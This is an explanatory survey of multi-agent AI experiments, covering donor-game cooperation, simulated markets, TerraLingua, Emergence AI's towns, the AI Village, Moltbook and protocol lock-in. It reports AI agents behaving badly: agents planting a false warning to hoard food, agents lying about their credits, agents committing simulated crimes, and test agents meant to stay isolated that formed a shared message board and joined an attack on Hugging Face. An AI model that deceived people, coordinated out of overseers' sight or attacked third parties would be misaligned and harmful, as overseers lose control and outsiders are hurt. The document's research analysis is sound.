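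Conversations can also vary in detail and still end similarly. Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, and subtracted the average for its topic. Debates between copies of the same model started out alike and then moved to a region typical of that model. When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's region, often by different amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano was easy to influence.

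Ko and Geiping's main evidence that these regions are separate is a score that is weaker than it seems. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies, and they treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But this distance already includes the spread of both models' replies, so the score exceeds 1 even if the two regions coincide. With equal spreads, coinciding regions would score 2, and the reported scores range from 1.50 to 4.08. Repeated debates provide better evidence, because they returned to similar regions with three different seeds. The regions also appeared when the agents were not told to argue for or against the topic.

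*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) models each agent as having a hidden anchor, a belief that influences it throughout the discussion, and finds that groups settle within the range of their members' anchors. If this holds for policy committees, members with similar anchors could reach only a narrow range of positions. A small shift within that range could still change the vote if two options were almost equally popular.

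### Auditing a result before relying on it

Ye and colleagues propose a procedure for checking whether a conclusion still holds when researchers change how they set up their agents. Their list of things to vary, TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations), separates changes in how the same information reaches an agent, such as its format, wording or order, from changes in the simulated system itself, such as the model, the memory length or the network.

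To audit a conclusion, the researcher first states it precisely, then chooses which features to vary and judges whether each one corresponds to something meaningful in the situation under study. In a simulated social network, for example, who is connected to whom is meaningful, but the layout of a persona description is not. Before seeing any results, the researcher also decides how large a change in the outcome would overturn the conclusion. The researcher then runs the variations, reports the size of their effects and limits the conclusion accordingly.

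A robustness audit can reach four verdicts. A conclusion is robust if it holds under all the variations tested, and scope-limited if it holds under only some of the meaningful conditions. It is implementation-sensitive if a supposedly irrelevant choice changes it substantially, and inconclusive if the evidence is too thin or imprecise to decide. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), which first set out the approach, argues that stronger claims need stronger audits and that policy advice needs the strongest.

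Ye and colleagues applied the procedure to the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably, and classified the claim as implementation-sensitive because of the list's effect. They also audited a simulated social network in which 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation chose whose posts to share or answer. When a profile was written in prose instead of bullet points, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7 per cent of the time, but the same person to respond to only 55.1 per cent of the time. Interaction across opinion groups also rose by about 5 percentage points. The verdict on whether the network formed an echo chamber was inconclusive because the researchers had not defined how much separation between groups would count as one.

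The procedure depends heavily on which features the researcher judges meaningful. If a researcher classifies a troublesome feature as meaningful, a conclusion that would otherwise be implementation-sensitive becomes merely scope-limited. Ye and colleagues ask researchers to explain each classification, so readers can at least challenge it. The same procedure could help an operator decide whether to rely on a committee's recommendation. If the committee recommends option B in 19 of 20 rewordings, the exact wording hardly matters, but if it does so in only eight, the recommendation depends largely on the question's wording.

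## Cooperation across generations of agents

Operators regularly replace AI agents with newer ones and often carry over a prompt or strategy that worked. A population can therefore keep a behaviour after all the agents that started it have been replaced. Cultural transmission is the passing of behaviour from one generation to the next through communicated information. Experiments with committees or naming games keep the same agents throughout, so they cannot show whether the first generation determines how later ones behave.

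### The donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied cooperation across generations of agents with the donor game. Twelve agents running the same model each start with 10 units of a resource. Every round, the program pairs them at random, and one agent in each pair, the donor, decides how much to give up. The recipient receives twice that amount, so each gift increases the group's total but reduces the donor's own holdings. If both agents hold 10 units and the donor gives 5, the donor ends up with 5 and the recipient with 20, which raises the pair's total from 20 to 25.

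Donors become recipients in the next round, but no two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor. Generosity can still benefit the donor through indirect reciprocity, where agents help those who are known to help others. To make this possible, the donor sees how much the recipient gave away in the previous round as a share of what it had, what the receiver of that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

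After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survive and six newcomers replace the rest. Each newcomer receives the survivors' strategies and final scores, and is prompted to modify this advice into its own strategy. A run lasts ten generations. The agents are told to maximise their own resources, but not how many rounds they will play.

Agents that receive in the last round have an unfair advantage. If everyone gave half in every round, the last recipients would finish with about 577 units and the last donors with 211. Each generation therefore played the game twice, so that every agent received in the final round of one game, and survival depended on each agent's average result across the two games.

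### Results by model and by run

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation developed in three runs and failed in two. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, several runs improved at first and then collapsed. With GPT-4o, average resources declined over the generations in all five runs.

Final resources exaggerate differences in generosity because gifts compound. The average agent ends with about 19 units if every agent gives 10 per cent in every round, 394 if they give 50 per cent, about 5,400 at 80 per cent and 30,720 at 100 per cent. The charts in an extended abstract by Vallinder and Hughes (2025) therefore use scales up to 6,000 for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o.

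The first generation's level of cooperation may explain why the Claude runs differed. In the two runs that failed, first-generation agents gave away 44 and 47 per cent on average, compared with 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population below some threshold of initial cooperation is bound to end in mutual defection.

Five runs are weak evidence for a threshold. Even if early generosity had no effect, there would be a one in ten chance that the two failed runs were also the two least generous. The researchers plotted ten more Claude runs but did not report their first-generation donations. They also did not control the first generation's strategies, so something else about those strategies could have caused both the low donations and the later failure. A stronger test would assign the first generation's strategies and run each starting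 set many times.

### How strategies changed between generations

One first-generation Claude strategy starts by donating 40 per cent, then donates the average of the three donations it can see. If all agents follow it, they keep donating 40 per cent. A tenth-generation Claude strategy also averages the visible donations, but it starts at 62 per cent, gives most weight to the recipient's last donation and adds 19 percentage points. If all agents follow this strategy, donations rise to its upper limit of 89 per cent.

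The later strategy also treats free riders, who take without giving, more harshly. Suppose a recipient has just given nothing while everyone else gave the usual amount. The first strategy gives this recipient 27 per cent instead of 40, while the later one, leaving out some small adjustments, gives it 25 per cent instead of 89. GPT-4o's strategies became less generous over the generations. One from the first generation starts by giving 20 per cent, while examples from the tenth start by giving 6 and 1 per cent.

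In the best run of each model, donations rose by an average of 4.35 per cent per generation with Claude and 1.23 per cent with Gemini, and fell by 1.65 per cent with GPT-4o. Selection favoured more generous agents in six generations of the Claude run but only two of the GPT-4o run.

Newcomers read advice and modify it, so an early strategy can influence agents that never met its author. How long that influence lasts depends on how newcomers revise the advice.

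### Reputation and punishment

The simplest form of reputation is an image score, which rises when an agent gives and falls when it refuses. A strategy of helping only recipients with a good score can resist free riders if q × b > c, where c is the cost of a gift, b is its benefit and q is the probability that the donor knows the recipient's score. In the donor game, b is twice c, so q must exceed one half.

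Image scoring lowers a donor's score for any refusal, even a refusal to help a free rider. Agents that give to everyone do as well as those that discriminate, and once unconditional givers are common, free riders can return. A more stable norm excuses a refusal if the recipient had a bad reputation, but applying it requires information about the recipient's earlier partner. When Vallinder and Hughes shortened the visible record from three rounds to one, cooperation grew less with Claude and no longer grew with Gemini. Changing the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not alter the overall pattern.

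In another version, a donor could spend x units to destroy 2x of the recipient's resources. Such punishment has helped people to cooperate in laboratory experiments. With this option, average resources rose with Claude, fell sharply with Gemini and hardly changed with GPT-4o. Gemini agents punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters, which destroyed much of what they had. Claude agents punished in only 0.06 per cent, a handful of times across all five runs. The threat of punishment may have been enough to make Claude agents more generous, but with so few runs and such large differences between runs, the gain could also be due to chance.

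### Change without selection

Donations can rise even when selection does not favour generosity, because a model may tend to revise any advice in the same direction. If newcomers always give 8 percentage points more than the survivors whose advice they read, replacing half of the group raises the average by 4 points per generation, even if the survivors are chosen at random. That is roughly the pace of the best Claude run. This kind of change is called drift, and if it consistently goes in one direction, it shows a bias in how the model rewrites text.

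Vallinder and Hughes raised this possibility themselves. Newcomers were often more generous than the survivors in the best Claude run and often less generous in the best GPT-4o run. The researchers suggested comparing newcomers' strategies against a fixed background population, but did not run that comparison. Another way to expose the bias is to remove selection, as *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) does with language models that repeatedly rewrite computer programs.

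### A market with a neutral condition

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, added such a condition to an experiment with 20 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents worked on the same problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. A wrong answer cost 500 in the accuracy market and nothing in the token market, where agents instead paid 1 unit for every token they wrote.

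Agents that went bankrupt left the market. To replace each one, the program randomly picked one of the five most profitable agents and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". Agents never learned the payment rules or their own results, so they could not plan around them. At the initial accuracy of 37 per cent, an agent in the accuracy market lost 215 units per round on average and went bankrupt after about five rounds.

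The neutral condition had no payments. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding prompts with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
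| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition, where nothing rewarded it. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117), but ten runs are too few to rule out a bias towards prompts that ask for more careful work. In the accuracy market, accuracy rose by 57 points but ended 27 points above the neutral condition, so comparing only the first and last rounds would overstate the effect of selection. In the token market, the same comparison would understate it, because accuracy fell by 27 points but ended 57 points below the neutral condition.

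Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four market changes to selection. The fourth, an increase in tokens in the accuracy market, did not differ significantly from the neutral condition. Drift was probably weaker in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition, because the accuracy market replaced an average of 0.74 agents per round and the neutral condition replaced two. This makes the significant difference in accuracy between the two conditions more convincing.

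Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although the market did not directly reward or penalise it. Agents that wrote less tended to make more mistakes (correlation 0.82), so selecting for short answers also favoured wrong ones. The surviving prompts included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator".

In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founding prompt. Even so, no token-market run ended with higher accuracy than any accuracy-market run. Chance may have influenced which founding prompt survived, but the payment rule determined how its descendants behaved. In the donor game, however, the same rules led to both cooperation and failure, probably because generosity benefits an agent only if enough others reward it, whereas an agent's income from arithmetic does not depend on how the others answer.

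The market study used a different model and task, so it does not show how much of Claude's growing generosity in the donor game was drift. A neutral version of the donor game would pick survivors by lottery. It would also have to hide or shuffle their scores, since newcomers could otherwise reintroduce selection by following the advice of the highest-scoring survivors.

Drift also appears in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), which describes three separate lines of models that copied themselves with variations. The line selected for a block-catching task improved its score from 0.475 to 0.96 in 72 steps. In another line, the models carried a story that played no part in selection, and its meaning drifted from the original.

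### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the donor game with models from 2025 or 2026. In the closest study, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. He then simulated groups of 12 agents with a Moran process, in which higher-scoring agents are more likely to be copied and each copy replaces another agent. A run ends when all the agents have the same attitude.

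Without selection, an attitude's chance of taking over equals its initial share, which is 33 per cent for four agents out of 12 and 67 per cent for eight. This is the neutral baseline for the table, which shows how often aggressive strategies took over in 500 runs. "Refined" means that the model first criticised and rewrote its own strategies.

| Model | First drafts, 4 of 12 aggressive | First drafts, 8 of 12 aggressive | Refined, 4 of 12 aggressive | Refined, 8 of 12 aggressive |
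|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 23% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 21% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 27% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 4% | 28% |
| No selection | 33% | 67% | 33% | 67% |

With first drafts of the strategies, selection worked against aggression even when aggressive agents began in the majority. Refinement made aggressive strategies more competitive, and for three of the models an aggressive majority then took over almost as often as it would by chance. Random errors had a similar effect. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, aggressive majorities took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs, depending on the model and prompt.

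Models still differ in how much they cooperate, but their ranking has changed. GPT-4o was the least cooperative model in the donor game, while GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative in the later study. The two studies used different games, so the model's generation may not be the only reason for the change. Runs that start the same way also continue to end differently, as happened with refined Claude strategies.

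In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) let 25 models choose their own moves in 38 games, without replacing any agents. Larger recent Claude models cooperated between 69 and 71.5 per cent of the time. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over four generations. An operator who upgrades to a new version cannot assume it will be as cooperative as the last.

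Cooperation is harder to sustain in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who chose one of three recent models and told it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. Users tended to copy the choices of more successful peers. Depending on the game, 9 to 19 per cent of users ended up with the collective instruction when the agents played in groups of 64, compared with 18 to 56 per cent in groups of four. If users had only changed their instructions at random, the share would have been 50 per cent.

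### Choices that affect later generations

An operator can write the first generation's strategies instead of leaving them to chance. In Zúñiga Bolívar's results, the value of doing this depends on the strategies. Doubling the initial number of aggressive agents raised the chance of an aggressive takeover by 10 percentage points with Claude's first drafts and by 36 with its refined strategies. Newer models may need this help to start cooperating, since *CoopEval* reports that recent models consistently defect in one-off social dilemmas.

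The operator also decides what newcomers inherit. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents in a simulation of a shared resource vote on a written norm, and the program shows the winning text to everyone in the next round. Agents can also pass on reputations in words. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested agents can exchange public gossip while playing a donation game. According to the summary of this study in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), gossip can sustain cooperation when agents read one another's messages before deciding.

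Keeping the richest individuals as survivors can reward an agent for giving less than its neighbours. Keeping the groups with the highest total wealth would reward generosity more directly, though Vallinder and Hughes did not test this. Willis and colleagues think a similar effect explains why small groups cooperated more in two of their three games. A group of four is more likely than a group of 64 to contain only cooperative agents, and such a group can earn enough for others to copy its members. However survivors are chosen, an operator should also monitor qualities that it does not reward, as the token market shows.

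Replacing fewer agents each generation slows drift, but it also slows the spread of better strategies. In the example with newcomers who give 8 points more than the survivors, replacing two of the 12 agents instead of six would reduce the rise from 4 points per generation to about 1.3. Turnover alone does not explain why so few founding prompts survived in the token market, because five times as many survived in the neutral condition, which replaced agents at almost the same rate. An operator who wants to preserve a variety of strategies could therefore keep the same turnover rate and let newcomers learn from more than the top few agents.

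## Long-running worlds of AI agents

In the donor game, newcomers inherited only what the experimenters passed on. Other projects let agents keep memories, use tools and share an environment for days or months, and the agents themselves decide what to leave behind. Their notes, laws, code and chat messages accumulate, and later arrivals find them. These worlds are more like real deployments than a short game is, but they are expensive to run, so there are few replicates or none.

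### How a record outlasts its author

A persistent record stays in the shared environment until an agent changes or removes it, so it is more durable than advice that agents pass on in conversation. Suppose each generation repeats a piece of advice to the next with a probability of 0.9. The chance that the advice gets through ten steps is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, because it is lost if any one generation fails to repeat it. If the first generation instead writes the advice on a sign that 90 per cent of later agents read, the tenth generation is as likely to read it as the second, provided the sign is still there. If each generation has a 5 per cent chance of destroying the sign, it has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten generations.

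*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a world built around such records. Twenty agents start on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, each with 50 units of energy. An agent loses one unit per step, gains more by finding food, and dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps. Each agent has a personality, which is a list of scores for traits such as openness and dominance. It can spend energy to create offspring, which inherit a slightly altered version of these scores. From one step to the next, an agent keeps only a private note of up to 250 tokens.

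Agents can also write artifacts, named pieces of text that they leave in a cell or carry. An artifact can last indefinitely. Any agent in the same cell sees the text in its prompt and can rewrite, take or destroy it. One agent put up markers to find its own way around, and others later used them to find food. Another wrote a false warning that food was scarce in the south, to keep the food there for itself. A warning like that can mislead agents born after its author's death, because they can't tell from the text why it was written.

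In one run, an agent posted an order at step 2603 for everyone to report to a certain cell. Between steps 2664 and 2707, agents posted manifestos against such orders, and at step 2790 a new order threatened unauthorised collaborators with destruction. Since no agent lives longer than 100 steps, everyone alive at step 2603 had died before the new order appeared. The artifacts preserved the dispute for later agents, although agents could also have passed it on in messages.

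### What TerraLingua varied

The researchers ran eight versions of this world for up to 3,000 steps, with five random seeds each. All agents ran the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In the standard version, food is scarce, agents see only the current step, and the prompt lets them choose their own goals. The table shows averages for five versions. The last column gives the length of the longest chain of artifacts in which each builds on an earlier one, as identified by another language model.

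| Version | Steps until the population died out or the run ended | Artifacts per agent | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.31 | 175 |
| Artifacts that agents cannot read | 2,251 | 3.29 | 51 |
| No mention of goals in the prompt | 1,590 | 2.33 | 152 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 | 200 |
| Last 20 steps and plentiful food | 419 | 3.70 | 102 |

A sixth version urged agents to create and innovate. They wrote 9.62 artifacts each but neglected to look for food, and their populations lasted only 108 steps on average. The remaining two versions removed the personalities and deducted energy for each artifact.

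Agents built much longer chains when they could read artifacts. The chains of 51 in the unreadable version are odd, because no agent there could see an existing artifact. The links may come from the agents' own memories and messages, or from errors by the model that identified them, and some of the links in the standard version probably have the same origin. But populations in the unreadable version lasted longer and had more time to form chains, so the comparison may understate the effect of reading.

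*TerraLingua* also concludes that a longer memory harms cultural development, and that agents do better to store knowledge in the environment. Populations with the longer memory died out sooner and wrote less, but they produced the longest chains of all, in less than half the time. The standard version scores higher only when the researchers divide chain lengths by the longest chain in the same run. The effect of plentiful food is also hard to judge, because that version had the longer memory too. Its populations lasted 419 steps on average, compared with 755 in the version that changed only memory, but with five runs each and widely varying lifetimes, the difference could be due to chance.

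The paper argues that early artifacts create path dependence by constraining what agents write later. The chains make this plausible, but none of the eight versions tests it. An experimenter could test it by copying a running world at step 500, removing one influential artifact from half of the copies, and continuing each copy with new random events. Comparing the five seeds is not enough, because a new seed also changes the agents' personalities and positions. The study's design can distinguish the effect of a large rule change from chance, but it provides no evidence about the effect of the model, because every run used the same one.

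### Two planted texts in a public world

In late July 2026, Cognizant opened a TerraLingua world to the public. *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) describes how the company planted a satirical scripture there, with six commandments about ranking well with language models. Only eight agents read the original, but later generations expanded its rules into more than 2,550. A hostile faction then destroyed 98.6 per cent of the accumulated text. The surviving text was mainly about telling the truth and respecting consent. The scripture had a large effect on the world, but the company could not have predicted the result from the scripture's contents.

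Someone also added the *Rubaiyat*, a classic collection of Persian poetry, which only five agents read. By then, one agent's habit of writing verse had spread through about 28 generations of descendants, who produced nearly 6,000 poems. The *Rubaiyat* apparently made no difference, although eight readers were enough to start a movement in the other case. It may have arrived too late, like red balls added to an urn after 1,000 draws, or the difference may be due to chance. We can't tell which from a single world, and Cognizant chose these stories because they were among the most striking of the first week.

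### Emergence AI's towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from the company Emergence AI, compares five simulated towns of ten agents each over 15 days. The main difference between the towns was the model their agents used. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The towns had the same buildings, roles, rules, starting resources, weather and news. Agents had more than 120 tools, kept diaries and records of their relationships, and could pass laws with 70 per cent of the vote. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the software allowed them. Agents died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them.

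The next table takes its data on survival and laws from the paper and its crime totals from Emergence AI's own post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. For the mixed town, the post gives a total of 352 crimes, while the paper's counts for each agent add up to 237.

| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
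| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | 15 |

Crime totals are a poor guide to how a town fared. The Grok town lasted only about four days, but its agents committed roughly 46 crimes a day, the same rate as in the Gemini town, where everyone survived. The GPT-5-mini agents were almost entirely peaceful but died within seven days because they did not take the actions needed to survive. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent begged others for credits and claimed to have none when the town's accounts showed it had some.

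Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times" and found the same broad outcome every time, but they do not say how many runs they did and report figures from only one run per town. If every Grok town collapsed and every Claude town survived, the model is a much better explanation than chance. The broad outcome would then depend on a choice made before the first day, and early events within a run would affect only the details. Smaller differences, such as 32 new articles in one town and 12 in another, could still be due to chance. The researchers also used cheaper models to limit costs, so the results may not apply to the same companies' strongest models.

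The towns differed visibly within the first week, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that early observations could predict how a long deployment will end. Their evidence is limited because two of the five towns had already died out by the end of that week. Someone who knew which model a town used could also have predicted its outcome from earlier runs, without observing the town. Early observations would be more useful if researchers could use them to predict which of several towns with the same model will collapse, but testing that requires a configuration whose runs don't all end the same way.

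### The same model in different company

The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two GPT-5-mini agents and two Claude agents. The table shows the percentage of each model's actions that were crimes.

| Model | Town with only this model | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues attribute these changes to normative drift, in which an agent adapts to the norms of the agents around it. The best evidence is Grok's tenfold drop, which they suggest happened because more peaceful neighbours restrained the Grok agents. But if Grok agents tend to retaliate, ten would provoke one another far more often than three would, even if none adopted any norm. Claude's increase comes from three crimes by one agent, out of 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents, so a single incident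 could account for it.

Agents running on the same model also behaved very differently. Crimes made up 7.8 per cent of actions for one Gemini agent, 3.1 per cent for another and 0.6 per cent for the third. The first two committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's count. Their roles, their early encounters or chance could explain the gap. To separate these factors from the effect of the model, the researchers would have to run the mixed town many times and rotate the models among the roles.

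Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. The paper gives restraint among the agents as one possible reason, but the post from Emergence AI shows that seven of the ten agents died at the same time as crime levelled off. Fewer agents would commit fewer crimes even if the survivors behaved as before.

The same town also shows how an error in a shared record can direct later work. The surviving agents proposed creating a new member called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented. Lux never appeared, but the survivors spent several days preparing for the arrival, with a welcome protocol, a law on preserving the town's history and a public letter to the newcomer.

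### The AI Village

The AI Village, run by the British non-profit AI Digest, has operated since April 2025. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, an interview with AI Digest's founder, describes four agents, running Claude, o3 and Gemini models, that shared a group chat and had persistent memories. By the time of Shaastra's *how ai agents societies evolve*, the village had 15 agents. The agents use their own computers to work towards goals the organisers set, such as creating a popular puzzle game.

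There is only one village, and many things in it change at once. AI Digest's timeline shows that within a few weeks in late 2025, Grok 4 left, GPT-5.1 joined, the organisers extended the daily running time to four hours and the agents received a new goal. If the group then began to work differently, nobody could tell whether the cause was the new model, the longer hours, the goal or the group's history. Researchers can use the village to discover what can happen over many months, but not to separate the effect of a model from chance.

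Each agent's memory carries over from one goal to the next. According to the AI Village Blog, when the memory gets too long, the agent has to write a shorter version, and the organisers encourage it to keep as much as it can. Early details can still be lost over repeated rewrites. If a detail has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each rewrite, it has about an even chance of surviving 14 of them. Agents can recover lost information with a search tool. They ask about a range of dates, and another model reads the chat from that period and answers.

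In practice, the agents make little use of their records. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that they write guides for newcomers without pointing newcomers to them, and that they rediscover lessons they have already written down. In TerraLingua, by contrast, an artifact's text appears automatically in the prompt of any agent that enters its cell. The lasting influence of early events therefore depends on how a world displays its records, as well as whether it keeps them. The village's organisers could put the guides in every newcomer's prompt, but this would also spread any mistakes in them.

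### Moltbook and its human operators

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. On its homepage, as shown in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), Moltbook claimed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. By these figures, there was about one post for every two agents, so many agents had never written a post. Most of the agents have other jobs, such as writing code or assisting a person, and owners can choose whether to link their agents to a human account.

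Some themes spread across the site early on, including a mock religion called Crustafarianism. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cautions that public data cannot show how much of this activity came from the agents and how much from human prompting. Agents may have picked up the religion from one another's posts, or their owners may have read about it and told them to join in, and the posts would look the same either way.

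According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners also influence their agents by writing files that specify beliefs, personality and posting habits, though some owners leave their agents more freedom than others. The same study found that people bypassed the site's checks and ran large spam campaigns. This finding contradicts *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), which treats Moltbook as a society without human users. Measurements of all posts therefore mix the behaviour of agents, the intentions of their owners and the activity of people posing as agents, in unknown proportions.

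Several measurements suggest that agents on Moltbook influence one another only weakly. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) concludes that their interaction may be a thin imitation of human social media, without sustained exchange, or may take forms very different from human conversation. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* reports that the site has no consistent leaders and that votes and comments do not change how the agents behave. If so, an early popular post would have little effect on later ones, even though the site's archive preserves it.

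Moltbook's own instruction files also affect what agents do and how often. *Form Without Function* (2026) examines whether changes to these files alter activity on the site. These changes are closer to experiments than most events on Moltbook because they happen at known times and individual owners do not control them. But there is no second Moltbook that kept the old instructions, so researchers cannot rule out that other events at the same time caused a shift in activity. Because there is only one site, with an unknown mix of models and human instructions, measurements of overall activity cannot isolate the effect of a model.

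### A message board that nobody planned

Agents can also create a shared record against their operator's intentions. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them shared a message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agent that started the board passed its findings to a later arrival, along with a mistaken belief about how the test would be graded. The later agent became a key coordinator, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments traceable to it. Early messages helped shape the group's work, but METR does not show that they made the attack inevitable. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which gave them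 the same reason to cheat, and another board, set up about five hours earlier, was used far less.

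## Communication standards and market rules chosen early for AI agents

The simulated towns, the AI Village and Moltbook each had an operator who could rewrite the rules. Agents that belong to different companies have no common operator, so they need a shared protocol, a set of rules for how programs exchange messages. A protocol becomes a standard when many parties follow it, and each new user makes it more useful to the others by adding tools and agents to connect with. This network effect can turn a small early lead into a lasting one.

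### How a lead of 21 users decides a market

W. Brian Arthur, one of the economists who generalised the Pólya urn, showed this with a model of competing technologies. Suppose that developers arrive one at a time, and each chooses standard A or B and never switches. Half of them value A at 10 points and B at 8, the other half have the opposite tastes, and the two groups arrive in random order. Each standard's value rises by 0.1 for every developer already using it. A newcomer therefore chooses the standard they initially value less only when it leads by more than 20 developers, which is enough to outweigh the 2-point difference.

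Until one standard leads by 21 developers, all developers follow their own taste, so the lead moves up or down by one at random. The lead eventually reaches 21, after 441 developers on average (21²), and both types of developer then choose the leading standard. Each standard is equally likely to win. The winner's share climbs towards 100 per cent, whereas the share in a Pólya urn can settle at any value. A sponsor who recruits the first ten developers for A raises A's chance of winning from 50 to 74 per cent.

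Once the market has tipped, even a better standard may attract nobody. Suppose A leads by 1,000 users and somebody improves B by 3 points. Everyone would then be better off if they all used B. But a newcomer who chooses B alone gives up 100 points of network benefit. B would have to improve by more than 98 points to win over even those who like it best.

An adapter, a program that translates between two standards, weakens the network effect. If it lets the users of each standard reach half of the other's users, developers who prefer A keep choosing it until B leads by more than 40, and the market tips after 1,681 developers on average. If the adapter lets them reach 90 per cent, the lead has to exceed 200 and the average rises to about 40,000. If it lets them reach everyone, the market never tips.

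In *Path Dependence*, Gräbner-Radkowitsch and Kapeller (2024) divide such histories into three phases: an open one in which small events matter, one in which feedback narrows the possibilities, and lock-in. They note that the last two are often hard to tell apart in practice. The people who set a standard may therefore not notice when they can no longer change it easily.

### The dispute over QWERTY

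The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of a locked-in standard. In Paul David's account, as Castaldi and Dosi retell it, QWERTY appeared in 1868, and more efficient keyboards came later but could not displace it. Typists had learned QWERTY, so offices bought QWERTY machines, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). Much of the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard came from a 1944 US Navy study, which they considered poorly controlled and probably influenced by August Dvorak, who held the patent. They gave more weight to a 1956 government study, in which typists who retrained on Dvorak did no better than QWERTY typists who received extra practice. They also pointed out that QWERTY had faced many competing designs in its early decades.

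Their wider objection is about what counts as a failure. Keeping the old standard is sensible if switching would cost more than it gains, even if people starting afresh would choose differently. When the gains are larger, somebody can profit from organising the switch, for example by paying for the retraining. Arthur's developers cannot do this because they choose one by one and nobody owns either standard.

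The dispute weakens QWERTY as evidence that markets get stuck with inferior standards, but it does not refute the model, which shows only that this can happen. To show that it has happened with an agent protocol, researchers would have to measure how much better a rival protocol is and compare that gain with the full cost of switching.

Internet routing is a clearer case, and Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use it as a warning in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Networks tell each other which addresses they can reach through the Border Gateway Protocol, and any network can make a false claim. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider that meant to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide. A version with verifiable claims exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it because, as in Arthur's model, they benefit from switching only once enough others have switched. Here the flaw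 is not in doubt, but slow adoption is weaker evidence than permanent lock-in would be.

### What the two main agent protocols fix

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, such as a search engine or a company's files. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in 2025 so that agents could pass tasks to one another. An agent can use both, so the two protocols do not compete directly. MCP competes with other ways to connect agents to tools, and A2A competes with other ways to connect agents to one another.

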